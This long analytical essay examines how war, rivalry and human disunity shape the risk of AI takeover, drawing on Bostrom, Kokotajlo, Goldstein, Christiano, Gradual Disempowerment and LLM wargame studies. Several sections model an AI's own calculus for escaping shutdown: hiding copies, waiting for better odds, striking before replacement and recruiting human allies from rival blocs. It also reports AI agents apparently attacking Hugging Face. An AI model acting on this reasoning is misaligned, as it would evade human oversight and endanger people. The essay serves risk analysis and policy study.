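If humans unite a year before the AI exists, they have the most options. They can agree on inspections, decide who may order a shutdown and practise carrying one out. They can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks and prepare power grids for an attack. They might also slow the race that would have produced the AI. Early unity therefore makes a decisive advantage harder to gain and also makes premise 1 less likely to come true.

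Early unity would not guarantee safety. Governments can agree and still be wrong about an AI that has passed all of their tests. They could also watch the wrong projects. Bostrom thought that large projects would be fairly easy to monitor, but a small one designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace. Early unity would help more if dangerous AI needed huge data centres than if a small group could build it in a basement.

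If governments unite on 1 March, the outcome depends on how much time they have. A united response might take 10 days, because everyone agrees at once to cut the power, and a divided one 30 days, because governments argue about whose data centres to switch off first. If the AI needs 20 days to copy itself to safety, only the united response would stop it. If it needs five days, both responses would be too late, and if it needs 60, both would be in time. In the imagined case, the AI needs a month, so divided governments would be too late only narrowly, if at all.

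Uniting after 1 April is much less useful. If the AI has hidden copies in 1,000 places and searchers have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is about 0.004%. With copies in only 10 places, the chance would be about 90%. Nearly every country would also have to take part in the search, since one government that refused to allow it could leave the AI a safe place to recover.

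A few surviving copies of an AI wouldn't necessarily be a takeover. An AI that once used a giant data centre might do very little on a handful of stolen servers. A united humanity could ration chips and watch for large uses of electricity, which might keep the AI weak for years. Humanity could even shut down most of the world's computers, although that would itself be a disaster. Karnofsky would be less hopeful, because he thinks a huge AI population could fit into a small space, perhaps underground. Whether it would be hopeless to unite late therefore depends partly on how much hardware an AI needs to remain dangerous.

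### Fighting together and sharing warnings

Human unity can mean sharing evidence, warning one another and agreeing to shut systems down. Shared warnings give people more time to act while an AI is still weak. People who doubt that unity would help usually imagine humans fighting side by side against a superintelligence, when even their combined strength may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues believe that people could stop a superintelligence only before it became one. If they are right, sharing warnings is more important, as long as there are warning signs to notice.

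Suppose an AI is breaking into computer networks in six countries, and each country has a 20% chance of noticing in any given week. A government that relies on its own experts has a 49% chance of finding out within three weeks. If all six governments share their warnings, the chance rises to 98%. If the AI needs only three days to reach safety, the figures are about 9% and 44%, and even a successful warning leaves people less than three days to check it, agree on a plan and act. If the warning time is short enough, sharing information no longer helps, however willing governments are to share it.

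Recent experience suggests that the first step alone can take more than a week. Rendall and colleagues cite the official reports on an attack on the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them, so the delay was not too long in this case. But a more capable system might have used that time to make itself impossible to contain, and hostile governments might have taken longer to work out whose system was responsible.

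Rivalry makes warnings harder to believe. If China told the United States that the best American AI was misaligned and should be switched off, American officials would wonder whether China was trying to slow them down. They might ask for proof that China couldn't give without revealing how it had spied on the system. This problem exists even if both governments want to prevent a takeover. Inspectors whom both sides already trust could help, but they would need access before the emergency began.

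An AI planning a takeover would also try to avoid giving any warning. Karnofsky compares it to a population preparing a revolution, which mostly holds off attacking until it sees a chance to win. There might be scattered incidents, then a very quick shift from peace to open conflict. It is reasonable to expect this of AIs that can wait and coordinate well, but some may not be able to do either.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an AI might attack while it is still weaker than humanity. It might overestimate its chances, have a smaller goal than world domination, or expect its developers to replace it soon. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning now and a 60% chance if it can wait a year. Waiting is better if its chance of remaining undetected and in use for that year is above about 8%. If its developers replace their models every few months, its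 chance of lasting the year may be lower than that, and a desperate attempt now could be its best option.

Early takeover attempts would be dangerous, but most would probably fail, and they would give humans evidence of misalignment before stronger systems arrived. Unity would then matter a good deal, because governments could compare what they had learned and agree on how to handle the next generation of systems. But threatening a joint shutdown is also risky. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in which humans fear an AI is about to overpower them, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each has a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

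If an AI could gain a decisive advantage within hours, governments would have to agree beforehand on what would trigger a shutdown, and perhaps automate it. Such a system would sometimes react to false alarms. A rival might also trigger it to disable another country's AI during a crisis, so governments that distrust each other would be tempted to leave the system switched off.

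## An AI that needs human allies to win

An AI with only a partial advantage would lose to a united humanity, so it can win only if some people stay out of the fight or join its side. Conflict between states should therefore affect the outcome more in this scenario than in any other.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power for an AI to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning global damage with ten million or more deaths. The definition has no upper limit, so an AI that could defeat everyone would normally qualify too. A partial advantage is a major strategic advantage that falls short of a decisive one.

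An AI that needs human allies does not have to be superintelligent. Sotala argues that one or two "crucial capabilities" could be enough, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. An AI might be ordinary at most things and still be dangerous because it is very good at winning people over. It would not need its own weapons if it had the support of someone who controls a nuclear arsenal. Sotala points out that such a person could start a world war with only human intelligence.

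### Joining one side of a war

Let H be humanity's total strength and a the AI's, and suppose that allies' strengths simply add up and the stronger side wins. Against a united humanity, the AI needs a > H. Now suppose humanity splits into two blocs at war, and the AI joins the one that holds a share s of H. Its side wins if

a + sH > (1 − s)H,

which simplifies to a > (1 − 2s)H.

If the blocs have strengths of 50 and 30, an AI fighting both needs a strength of more than 80. If the weaker bloc stays neutral, the AI needs more than 50. If the weaker bloc fights alongside it, the AI needs only more than 20. An ally helps the AI more than a neutral bloc does because the ally's strength is also added to the AI's.

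The AI's leverage depends on how evenly matched the blocs are. If two blocs each have a strength of 40, almost any AI could decide the winner, but if they have strengths of 70 and 10, the AI would need more than 60. The weaker bloc is also the more likely ally. The stronger one expects to win anyway, so it has less reason to risk an alliance with the AI, and it would be harder for the AI to control after the war.

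After winning the war, the AI would still have to overpower its ally to take charge. Suppose the AI's strength stays at 25, and the war leaves its ally with 15 and the defeated bloc with 20.

| Stage | Strengths | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity unites before the war | 25 against 80 | Humanity |
| The AI joins the weaker bloc | 25 + 30 against 50 | The AI's side |
| After the war, the blocs stay enemies | 25 against 15, then 25 against 20 | The AI |
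| After the war, the blocs unite | 25 against 35 | Humanity |

People therefore get a second chance to unite against the AI after the war, if they see the danger and forgive each other quickly enough. If the ally had given the AI factories and weapons during the war, raising its strength to 40, uniting afterwards would be too late.

War helps this AI by giving it an ally and by weakening that ally. Peacetime rivalry might still give it an ally, but that ally would have its full strength of 30, and the AI couldn't overpower it. The AI would have to make the ally dependent on it instead, which could take years.

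The model leaves out some important factors. An AI that runs on its ally's computers has little strength of its own if the ally can cut the power. The losing bloc might also use nuclear weapons before accepting defeat, which would leave less for anyone to control.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) describes three early sixteenth-century conquests in which a small force defeated far larger opponents. He argues that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think, because none of these conquerors had overwhelming technology.

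Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, and after the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, he recovered in the city of Tlaxcala. When he attacked the capital again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up at most about 1% of his army. In the model's terms, a was tiny and s was close to one half.

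Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. The emperor had just defeated his own brother in the war. Pizarro took the emperor hostage, later killed him, and allied with some of the Inca generals. The Spanish then ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

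The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons. He too exploited local conflicts to gain allies, whom Kokotajlo considers crucial to his success.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. A conqueror can start small because each victory brings allies for the next battle. In Mexico, the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of their former allies too, which corresponds to the second stage of the model.

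### How far the history supports the comparison

Some readers objected that the conquests in the Americas succeeded mostly because of disease, mainly smallpox. Kokotajlo at first accepted the caveat that such conquests are possible "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. And even if disease had cut the Incas' strength by nine tenths, 168 men would still have been vastly outnumbered. But an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders can weaken an army out of proportion to the number of deaths, and Afonso took ports rather than whole empires.

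If the caveat is right, a small invader needs an unusual breakdown to win, and preventing wars would help a good deal. If Kokotajlo was right to withdraw it, ordinary rivalries are enough, and ending a war would offer little protection unless the former enemies also stopped wanting to use the invader against each other.

According to a Publishers Weekly review, the historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that the Spaniards' native allies vastly outnumbered them and had their own political aims, so the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. A Kirkus review of his later work credits the fall of Tenochtitlan less to the Spanish than to indigenous leaders who had been waiting to rise against the emperor, Montezuma. An Oxford University Press article (2021) criticises the story of 500 heroic Spaniards for ignoring tens of thousands of Mesoamerican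 warriors, guides and translators.

Restall therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim that allies decided the outcome, but not his explanation of how the Spanish got them. Kokotajlo, a self-described non-expert, guesses that experience had made the conquerors more cunning in strategy and diplomacy. In a report by ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall treats the idea that the Aztecs fell to superior cunning as another myth, and attributes their fall to disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel. If he is right, an AI could win its first allies just by being useful to people who already hated their neighbours, without having to outwit them.

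A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* thinks Restall is less convincing when he plays down Spanish weapons. The troop numbers are unreliable because, according to HistoryNet, they come from conquistadors who exaggerated in the hope of getting land and money from the crown.

Kokotajlo also considers whether he picked his cases to fit. He thinks it can't be a coincidence that three men from the same small region and period conquered three separate empires, and he says he predicted a third case before he found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, and a search for failures would have been a better test. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he said perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and some attempts on India had probably failed too. The cases also aren't fully independent, since Pizarro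 presumably learned from Cortés. The cases show that a small force can win with local allies, but not how often it does.

The second stage was slower than the first. A reader discussing the talk pointed out that the Spanish left native power structures mostly intact for years, ruled through local elites, and treated the Tlaxcalans better than other groups. An AI that could copy itself might take over from its allies faster. But its allies might be able to switch it off, which the Tlaxcalans could not do to the Spanish.

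### Whether a divided humanity could make a deal

An AI with a partial advantage might prefer a bargain to a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of war to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would no more need to bargain with us than we need to bargain with ants.

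Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 1, a war would destroy 20% of them, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning. War is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the AI and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to humanity. Both do better under any peaceful split that gives each side more than that, and such splits exist because avoiding war saves the remaining 0.2.

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its own chance at 60%, it will demand at least 0.48. If humans put the AI's chance at only 20%, they will demand at least 0.64. The demands add up to 1.12, so no split satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because no test score translates into a chance of military victory, AIs and humans have never fought a war, and many people will assume that a machine can't win one. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff.

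Humans and the AI might also be unable to trust each other. If humans expect the AI to grow much stronger, they have a reason to attack early, like a state facing a rival's takeoff. Some bargains would also shift power, changing who could break the deal later. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken the humans.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the restrained side gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. Human enemies can base that trust on limits both recognise, such as sparing each other's cities, but that particular limit can't work with an AI that has no cities.

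Goldstein treats humanity as one party, and a divided humanity would find most of this harder. No one could commit all of humanity to an agreement. If ten governments each had an independent 95% chance of keeping a promise not to attack the AI, the chance that all ten would keep it is about 60%. Division also makes it harder to agree on who would win. The AI with a strength of 25 wins if humans stay divided and loses if they unite, so estimating its chances means predicting whether humans will unite. If the AI thought there was a 60% chance that they would stay divided, and humans thought 20%, the bargain would fail as above.

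Rival blocs would also bid against each other for the AI's help. A united humanity could offer this AI very little in return for peace, because the AI would expect to lose a war against it. A bloc facing defeat by its human enemies might offer much more for the AI's help in fighting them.

But unity could make a promise to spare the AI less believable, because the AI would have little reason to trust a world government that could destroy it at any time. With several independent powers, one might protect the AI if another broke the agreement. This could help keep the peace, but it would also give the AI a permanent ally. Goldstein's main remedy for growing AI power, a cap on capability improvements, would also work only if all the leading states accepted it.

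### When poor odds are good enough

An AI that can't win easily has to weigh attempting a takeover against cooperating. Suppose it values success at 1 and failure at 0, perhaps because humans would shut it down if it failed. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than the value it puts on cooperation. If it values cooperation at 0.3, it needs better than a 30% chance. An AI that was 99% sure of winning would make the attempt even if it valued cooperation at 0.95, so promises of good treatment are more likely to deter weaker AIs.

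Value fragility is the claim that even slightly different values lead to very different futures if powerful agents pursue them to the extreme. People usually cite it to explain why humans would hate a future run by a misaligned AI. But the AI might also find a future run by humans nearly worthless. Cooperation might then be worth only 0.02 to it, and a 3% chance of success would be enough to justify attempting a takeover.

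This is not inevitable. An AI might have mostly short-term goals, or want things that people could easily provide. It might also dislike what it would have to do to win. If many human groups shared the future, they might leave room for some of what the AI valued, and governments could try to ensure this by promising it a share.

Conflict between states could lead an AI to attempt a takeover because it makes human allies easier to find and governments' promises less reliable. Suppose conflict raises the AI's chance of success from 10% to 25% and lowers the value of cooperation from 0.3 to 0.2. Neither change alone would make an attempt worthwhile, but the two together would.

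A failed takeover attempt could still help the next AI. Sotala warns that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make coordination harder, so that another AI project goes wrong even more badly. Governments might then be less able to act on the evidence from the failed attempt.

### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48%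 supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. In a separate test, AI limited to human speed and message length did no better than coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

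These are strong results about written conversation with strangers, but they don't show that an AI could win over a government. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, with at most a pound at stake. Nobody asked them to betray an employer or hand over control of anything important. Officials also have colleagues who can object. Hackenburg et al. note that an AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade, because many communication systems check who is using them.

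AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An alliance would have to last longer than that. An AI that advised the same official every day could renew its influence, though nobody has tested this. Tlaxcala's experience suggests that an ally's own interests would matter more than how persuasive the AI was.

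### Why a state at war might refuse help

Wartime governments also restrict access to their networks, look for spies and expect tricks, so an unknown AI that offered to help would look like an enemy operation. A warning from elsewhere can make a government more cautious too. In the 1850s, the Japanese government heard from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming, and its leader kept well away from the Americans. Montezuma, by contrast, let Cortés into his capital and became his hostage.

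Conflict could therefore make states want an AI's help more while making them less willing to accept it. Suppose that in peacetime there is a 10% chance that some state is desperate enough to want the help, and a 50% chance that such a state would trust the AI. The chance of an alliance is then 5%. If war raises the chance of desperation to 60% but lowers the chance of trust to 10%, the chance of an alliance is 6%, almost the same as before.

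This argument is much stronger for an AI that has escaped or comes from abroad than for one that a state built itself. If the state trusted its own system as much in war as in peace, the chance of an alliance in the same example would rise from 5% to 30%. Security officers who check the system for enemy tampering may still miss goals it acquired in training. Sotala describes a related danger in companies, where an AI officially only gives advice, but nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring advice that has never been wrong. A general who was losing a war would have even more reason to follow such advice.

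Even if states were at peace, a company, a political movement or part of an army might ally with an AI to get its help. But a group with 5% of humanity's strength would reduce the strength the AI needs only from H to 0.9H. Such a group would make a large difference only if it first captured a powerful state or set several powerful states against each other.

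## War and crisis in a gradual loss of control

In a gradual loss of control, governments and companies hand power to AI systems because the systems do more and more work better or more cheaply than people. The systems don't have to seek power or win over human allies. War could speed this up by making human judgement seem too slow and human labour too scarce.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the question of why economies and states serve people. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies have to pay their workers, who then decide what other companies produce by how they spend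 their wages.

States need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make states more inclusive and responsive. Their example of a state without this dependence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its government has less reason to listen to citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

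AI could make every state more like a rentier state. Governments would get their revenue from taxes on AI profits, and automated police would carry out orders that human officers might refuse out of sympathy for a crowd. In the milder outcome that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy and other necessities, because AI systems put the same resources to more profitable use.

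In their list of dangers that racing makes worse, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this could happen even if every system did what its users intended. They add that such dangers can appear long after the first AGI, so a state that got through the race safely could still lose control later.

Citizens can lose influence over their government without an AI takeover. A few people might run a government that no longer needed its citizens. That would be a tyranny, and it would become a takeover only if the rulers also lost the ability to overrule their AI systems. Evidence that AI strengthens governments against their citizens is therefore only partly evidence about takeover.

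### Why a state at war would delegate more

Rivalry can put a military at a disadvantage for keeping people in charge. Suppose two air forces use AI to find targets. One has an officer check every recommendation, which takes five minutes, while the other acts within 30 seconds without a check. The slower air force loses little by checking in peacetime, but in a war its targets have often moved by the time the officer approves, so its commanders will want to drop the check. If they do, both sides will be acting without human review, and neither will have gained an advantage.

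*Gradual Disempowerment* lists this kind of competition as one of three reasons for states to adopt AI, along with cheaper administration and tighter control over officials. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The argument is plausible because it assumes only ordinary self-interest, but its plausibility doesn't show how large the effect of a war would be.

The effect of a war depends heavily on how long wartime delegation lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government leaves 20% of its important decisions to AI today. The share rises by two percentage points a year in peacetime and ten in war, and people can't take power back once the share reaches 80%. The table shows the effect of a four-year war starting now.

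| Scenario | Years until 80% |
|---|---|
| No war | 30 |
| War, and the government later reverses all of the extra delegation | 30 |
| War, and it reverses half | 22 |
| War, and it reverses none | 14 |

If the war started when the share was 45%, the government would reach 80% after three and a half years, before the fighting ended. Reversal would be impossible after that. A war that could be harmless early in the process could therefore decide the outcome near the end.

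### Faster decisions and fewer tests

Human review of AI recommendations is a useful check only if the reviewer has time to assess and reject them. An officer who reviews ten recommendations an hour has six minutes for each. At 600 an hour, that falls to six seconds, although a human still formally approves every decision. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that officials who rely on AI advice may come to follow it with so little thought that the AI is effectively in charge.

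The best-known example of such a check working is from September 1983, when Soviet early-warning computers reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. An automatic system might have passed the warning on. We can't tell from one case how often people catch such errors, but a government that removes the person to save a few minutes gives up this chance to catch them.

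Wartime governments also have reasons to shorten testing, since a weapon that arrives after the war can't help win it. Combat can then reveal faults that testing missed. American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo that the navy had hardly ever fired with a live warhead. It ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took almost two years to correct the faults that crews kept reporting. But combat would not reveal an AI system that fights well and pursues its own goals once nobody can correct it, so a war could leave commanders more confident in a misaligned AI than peacetime tests would have.

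### AI in command, production and surveillance

Armed forces began adopting language models when no great powers were at war with each other. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from July 2023 that the US Defense Department was testing five of them on military planning in a simulated conflict. In June and July 2025, the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

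Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that American national security agencies have begun to use language models, including business versions of the ones the public uses. Developers are also building tools to help senior officials plan for different scenarios and compare courses of action. In one hypothetical example, a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Elbaum and Panter don't document a case in which a model's advice changed a decision, so their account is stronger evidence that agencies are adopting these models than that they depend on them.

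War would probably spread AI well beyond the armed forces. A government that has to divide scarce steel, electricity and workers among thousands of factories might let AI do it, and the factories would then rely on it for their supplies. AI that searches messages for enemy saboteurs can also search them for strike leaders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with such tools could stop protests before they start, which would remove one of citizens' last ways to object to the rest of the system.

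### What remains when the war is over

Some measures adopted in a war or crisis last. In 1943, the US government began collecting income tax directly from wages to help pay for the war, and it still collects tax this way. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. But Britain, which introduced identity cards in 1939, abolished them in 1952. Tax withholding probably survived because it helped the government and most people hardly noticed it, while the cards annoyed people whenever a policeman asked to see one.

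AI that plans budgets or allocates supplies looks more like the tax measure, because it would be useful after the war and mostly invisible to the public. AI that watches people might provoke more resistance, although it could also help a government suppress that resistance.

Returning control to humans may also become impractical. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people and companies stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. If an army trains no human planners during a ten-year rivalry, it can't simply switch off its AI planning system afterwards. It would have to find teachers and wait for their students to gain experience, and until then it would be weaker than a rival that had kept its AI. Two governments that trusted each other could reduce their use of AI together, but that trust is unlikely if they have just fought a war or come close to one.

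### Soldiers and taxpayers

Large wars have often made governments more dependent on their people. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on demonstrators and joined them, and the tsar fell within days. In 1918, near the end of a war that had required millions of soldiers and factory workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Campaigners had demanded this reform for decades, and the war made it harder to refuse the vote to people the country had depended on to survive.

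War may not always weaken citizens. If it comes while armies still need huge numbers of people, citizens could use their bargaining power to secure rights, including a say over how the state uses AI. They would have less of this power as automation advances. A government that once had to keep the families of two million soldiers reasonably content might need only 50,000 technicians, and it could pay them well and ignore everyone else.

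A government might even automate its military to reduce its dependence on soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems that a government can control don't build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. That would appeal to a ruler who feared a mutiny like the one in Petrograd in 1917. Wars could therefore strengthen citizens at first, but later give governments a reason to replace them with AI.

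### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave as national leaders or their advisers. In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, eight copies of one model each led a country for 14 simulated days. They chose among 27 types of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

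All five models escalated at first, sometimes very suddenly, and all built up their armed forces. Among the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions, and the other two took them at most 0.21% of the time. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, took them about 7% of the time.

Payne (2026) tested much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before choosing an action, so they could bluff. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

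All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A government that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all four of its games against other models under those conditions. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

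The rules also rewarded escalation, because whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn. Real leaders would expect a nuclear war to ruin their own country too, so a model's choice not to concede in this game may partly reflect sensible play under odd rules.

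Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and asked what a state should do. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but every model recommended actual use in less than 2%.

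GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but it crossed the nuclear threshold in 64% of its games in Payne's. Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted answers, while Payne counted whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one. The actual share was 95%, and the rest of the difference probably comes from the game's rules and from each side reacting to the other's last move. A benchmark of separate questions can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a long crisis, while a game that rewards escalation can make it look more dangerous.

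For a government considering delegation, the models' inconsistency may be more worrying than their average answers. Across all models, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

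Elbaum and Panter argue that such results call for better instructions to the models, and that it is too early to restrict their use. They repeated the neutral scenario from the 2024 study with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling it to think about ways to de-escalate lowered its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by 48%. They used only one model, with ten runs per setting, and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Their result also suggests that an official who wanted a more aggressive adviser could raise the score by adding a few words to the instructions.

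None of the studies tested whether officials would follow the advice, or compared the models with human players in the same scenarios. They show that governments have good reasons to hesitate before delegating decisions in a crisis, but they provide much less evidence about takeover. The models pursued aims that the researchers had given them, and the deception that Payne recorded was aimed at the enemy. The games also gave the models no chance to resist replacement or to keep power after the crisis. The connection to takeover is indirect. An adviser that escalates makes a long war more likely, and a long war gives people more reasons to delegate.

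### From gradual loss to seizure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a path from gradual delegation to a sudden loss of control. In the slow first part, systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. War offers many tempting stand-ins of this kind. In Vietnam, American commanders judged progress partly by the number of enemy dead. The count was a poor measure of whether they were winning, and using it gave officers a reason to inflate it.

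In the second part of *What failure looks like*, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. Such a system may behave well for years, because good behaviour keeps it in use. Some will fail openly, as when an automated company runs off with its investors' money, or a law enforcement system seizes resources and tries to avoid being shut down. People fix these failures, but the fixes mostly catch systems that misbehave early and visibly. Eventually society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number of them failed together. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure and suggests it might come at a time of heightened vulnerability, such as a war.

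A war could make such a failure more likely in three ways. It puts systems in situations unlike their training, so more of them go wrong. It keeps the people who would repair them busy or cut off from one another. It also makes switching them off more dangerous. A country that turns off its automated air defences for a day would probably lose nothing in peacetime but might lose a city during a war.

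Slower repairs alone could turn a limited problem into one that keeps growing. Suppose ten systems fail, and each failure causes an average of 0.8 further failures before someone fixes it. The failures stop after a total of about 50. If war doubles the repair time and nothing else changes, each failure might cause 1.6 others. The tenth round of further failures would then add about 1,100, and each later round would be larger.

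But a chain of malfunctions is a takeover only if some of the systems use it to gain and keep power. This requirement is the main difference between Christiano's second part and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which doesn't require any AI to seek power. The two are compatible, though, because gradual delegation could put influence-seeking systems in charge of factories, weapons and communications, and a war could then give them the opportunity to act.

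Peace would remove only one of the possible triggers. If conflicts, natural disasters and cyberattacks large enough to trigger the failure each came once every 30 years on average, society would face one every 10 years. Without the conflicts, it would face one every 15 years. The extra five years would be valuable if people used them to find the influence-seeking systems or to reduce their dependence on automation, but otherwise the same failure would happen later.

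### Military caution

Armed forces have strong reasons not to trust a system that might be hacked or malfunction in battle. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. If such caution extended to other decisions, war might speed up delegation much less than the argument assumes.

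But a promise about nuclear launches doesn't cover the intelligence reports and lists of options that reach the person who decides. Nor does it cover supply planning or factory production, where a gradual loss of control would probably begin. Restraint can also erode quickly. In January 2024, Rivera and colleagues could still write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta strictly prohibited military uses of their models. Eighteen months later, two of these companies had contracts with the Defense Department. This shows how little a company's policy guarantees, even without a war between great powers, though it doesn't show that the department relies on the models carelessly.

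### Damage to the machines

War may also destroy the power stations and data centres that AI needs. This is a stronger objection to gradual scenarios than to a takeover by a single system, because gradual loss of control needs AI throughout the economy. Jedlička observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, and a major war could obviously interrupt it.

War might not reduce all uses of AI equally, though. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its armed forces use 10. A war destroys half of the total, and the government gives 30 of the remaining 50 units to the armed forces. Civilian AI shrinks from 90 units to 20, while military AI triples. People would become less dependent on AI at work and in their private lives, but the state would depend on it more. If the war had also killed many workers, the survivors would have a further reason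 to automate once they had rebuilt the power supply.

The objection is therefore convincing for a war so destructive that nobody can run advanced AI for decades. A smaller war could delay the loss of economic influence but still speed up the loss of control over the state.

### Would commerce be enough?

Companies may hand over control to AI without help from governments. Most of the economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about firms that automate to keep up with their competitors. A war makes less difference when this commercial pressure is stronger.

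In the earlier example, the war matters much less if delegation rises faster in peacetime. When the peacetime rate was two points a year, a four-year war brought the point of no return forward by 16 years, from year 30 to year 14, assuming the government never reversed the delegation added during the war. If commercial pressure pushed the peacetime rate up to six points a year, people would reach that point after ten years without a war and a little over seven with one, a difference of less than three years.

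Peacetime rivalry could matter more than the war in that case. Suppose a government would have used regulation to hold the rate at two points a year, but it doesn't regulate because it fears falling behind a rival, and the rate rises to six. People would then have 10 years instead of 30 to change course, even without a war.

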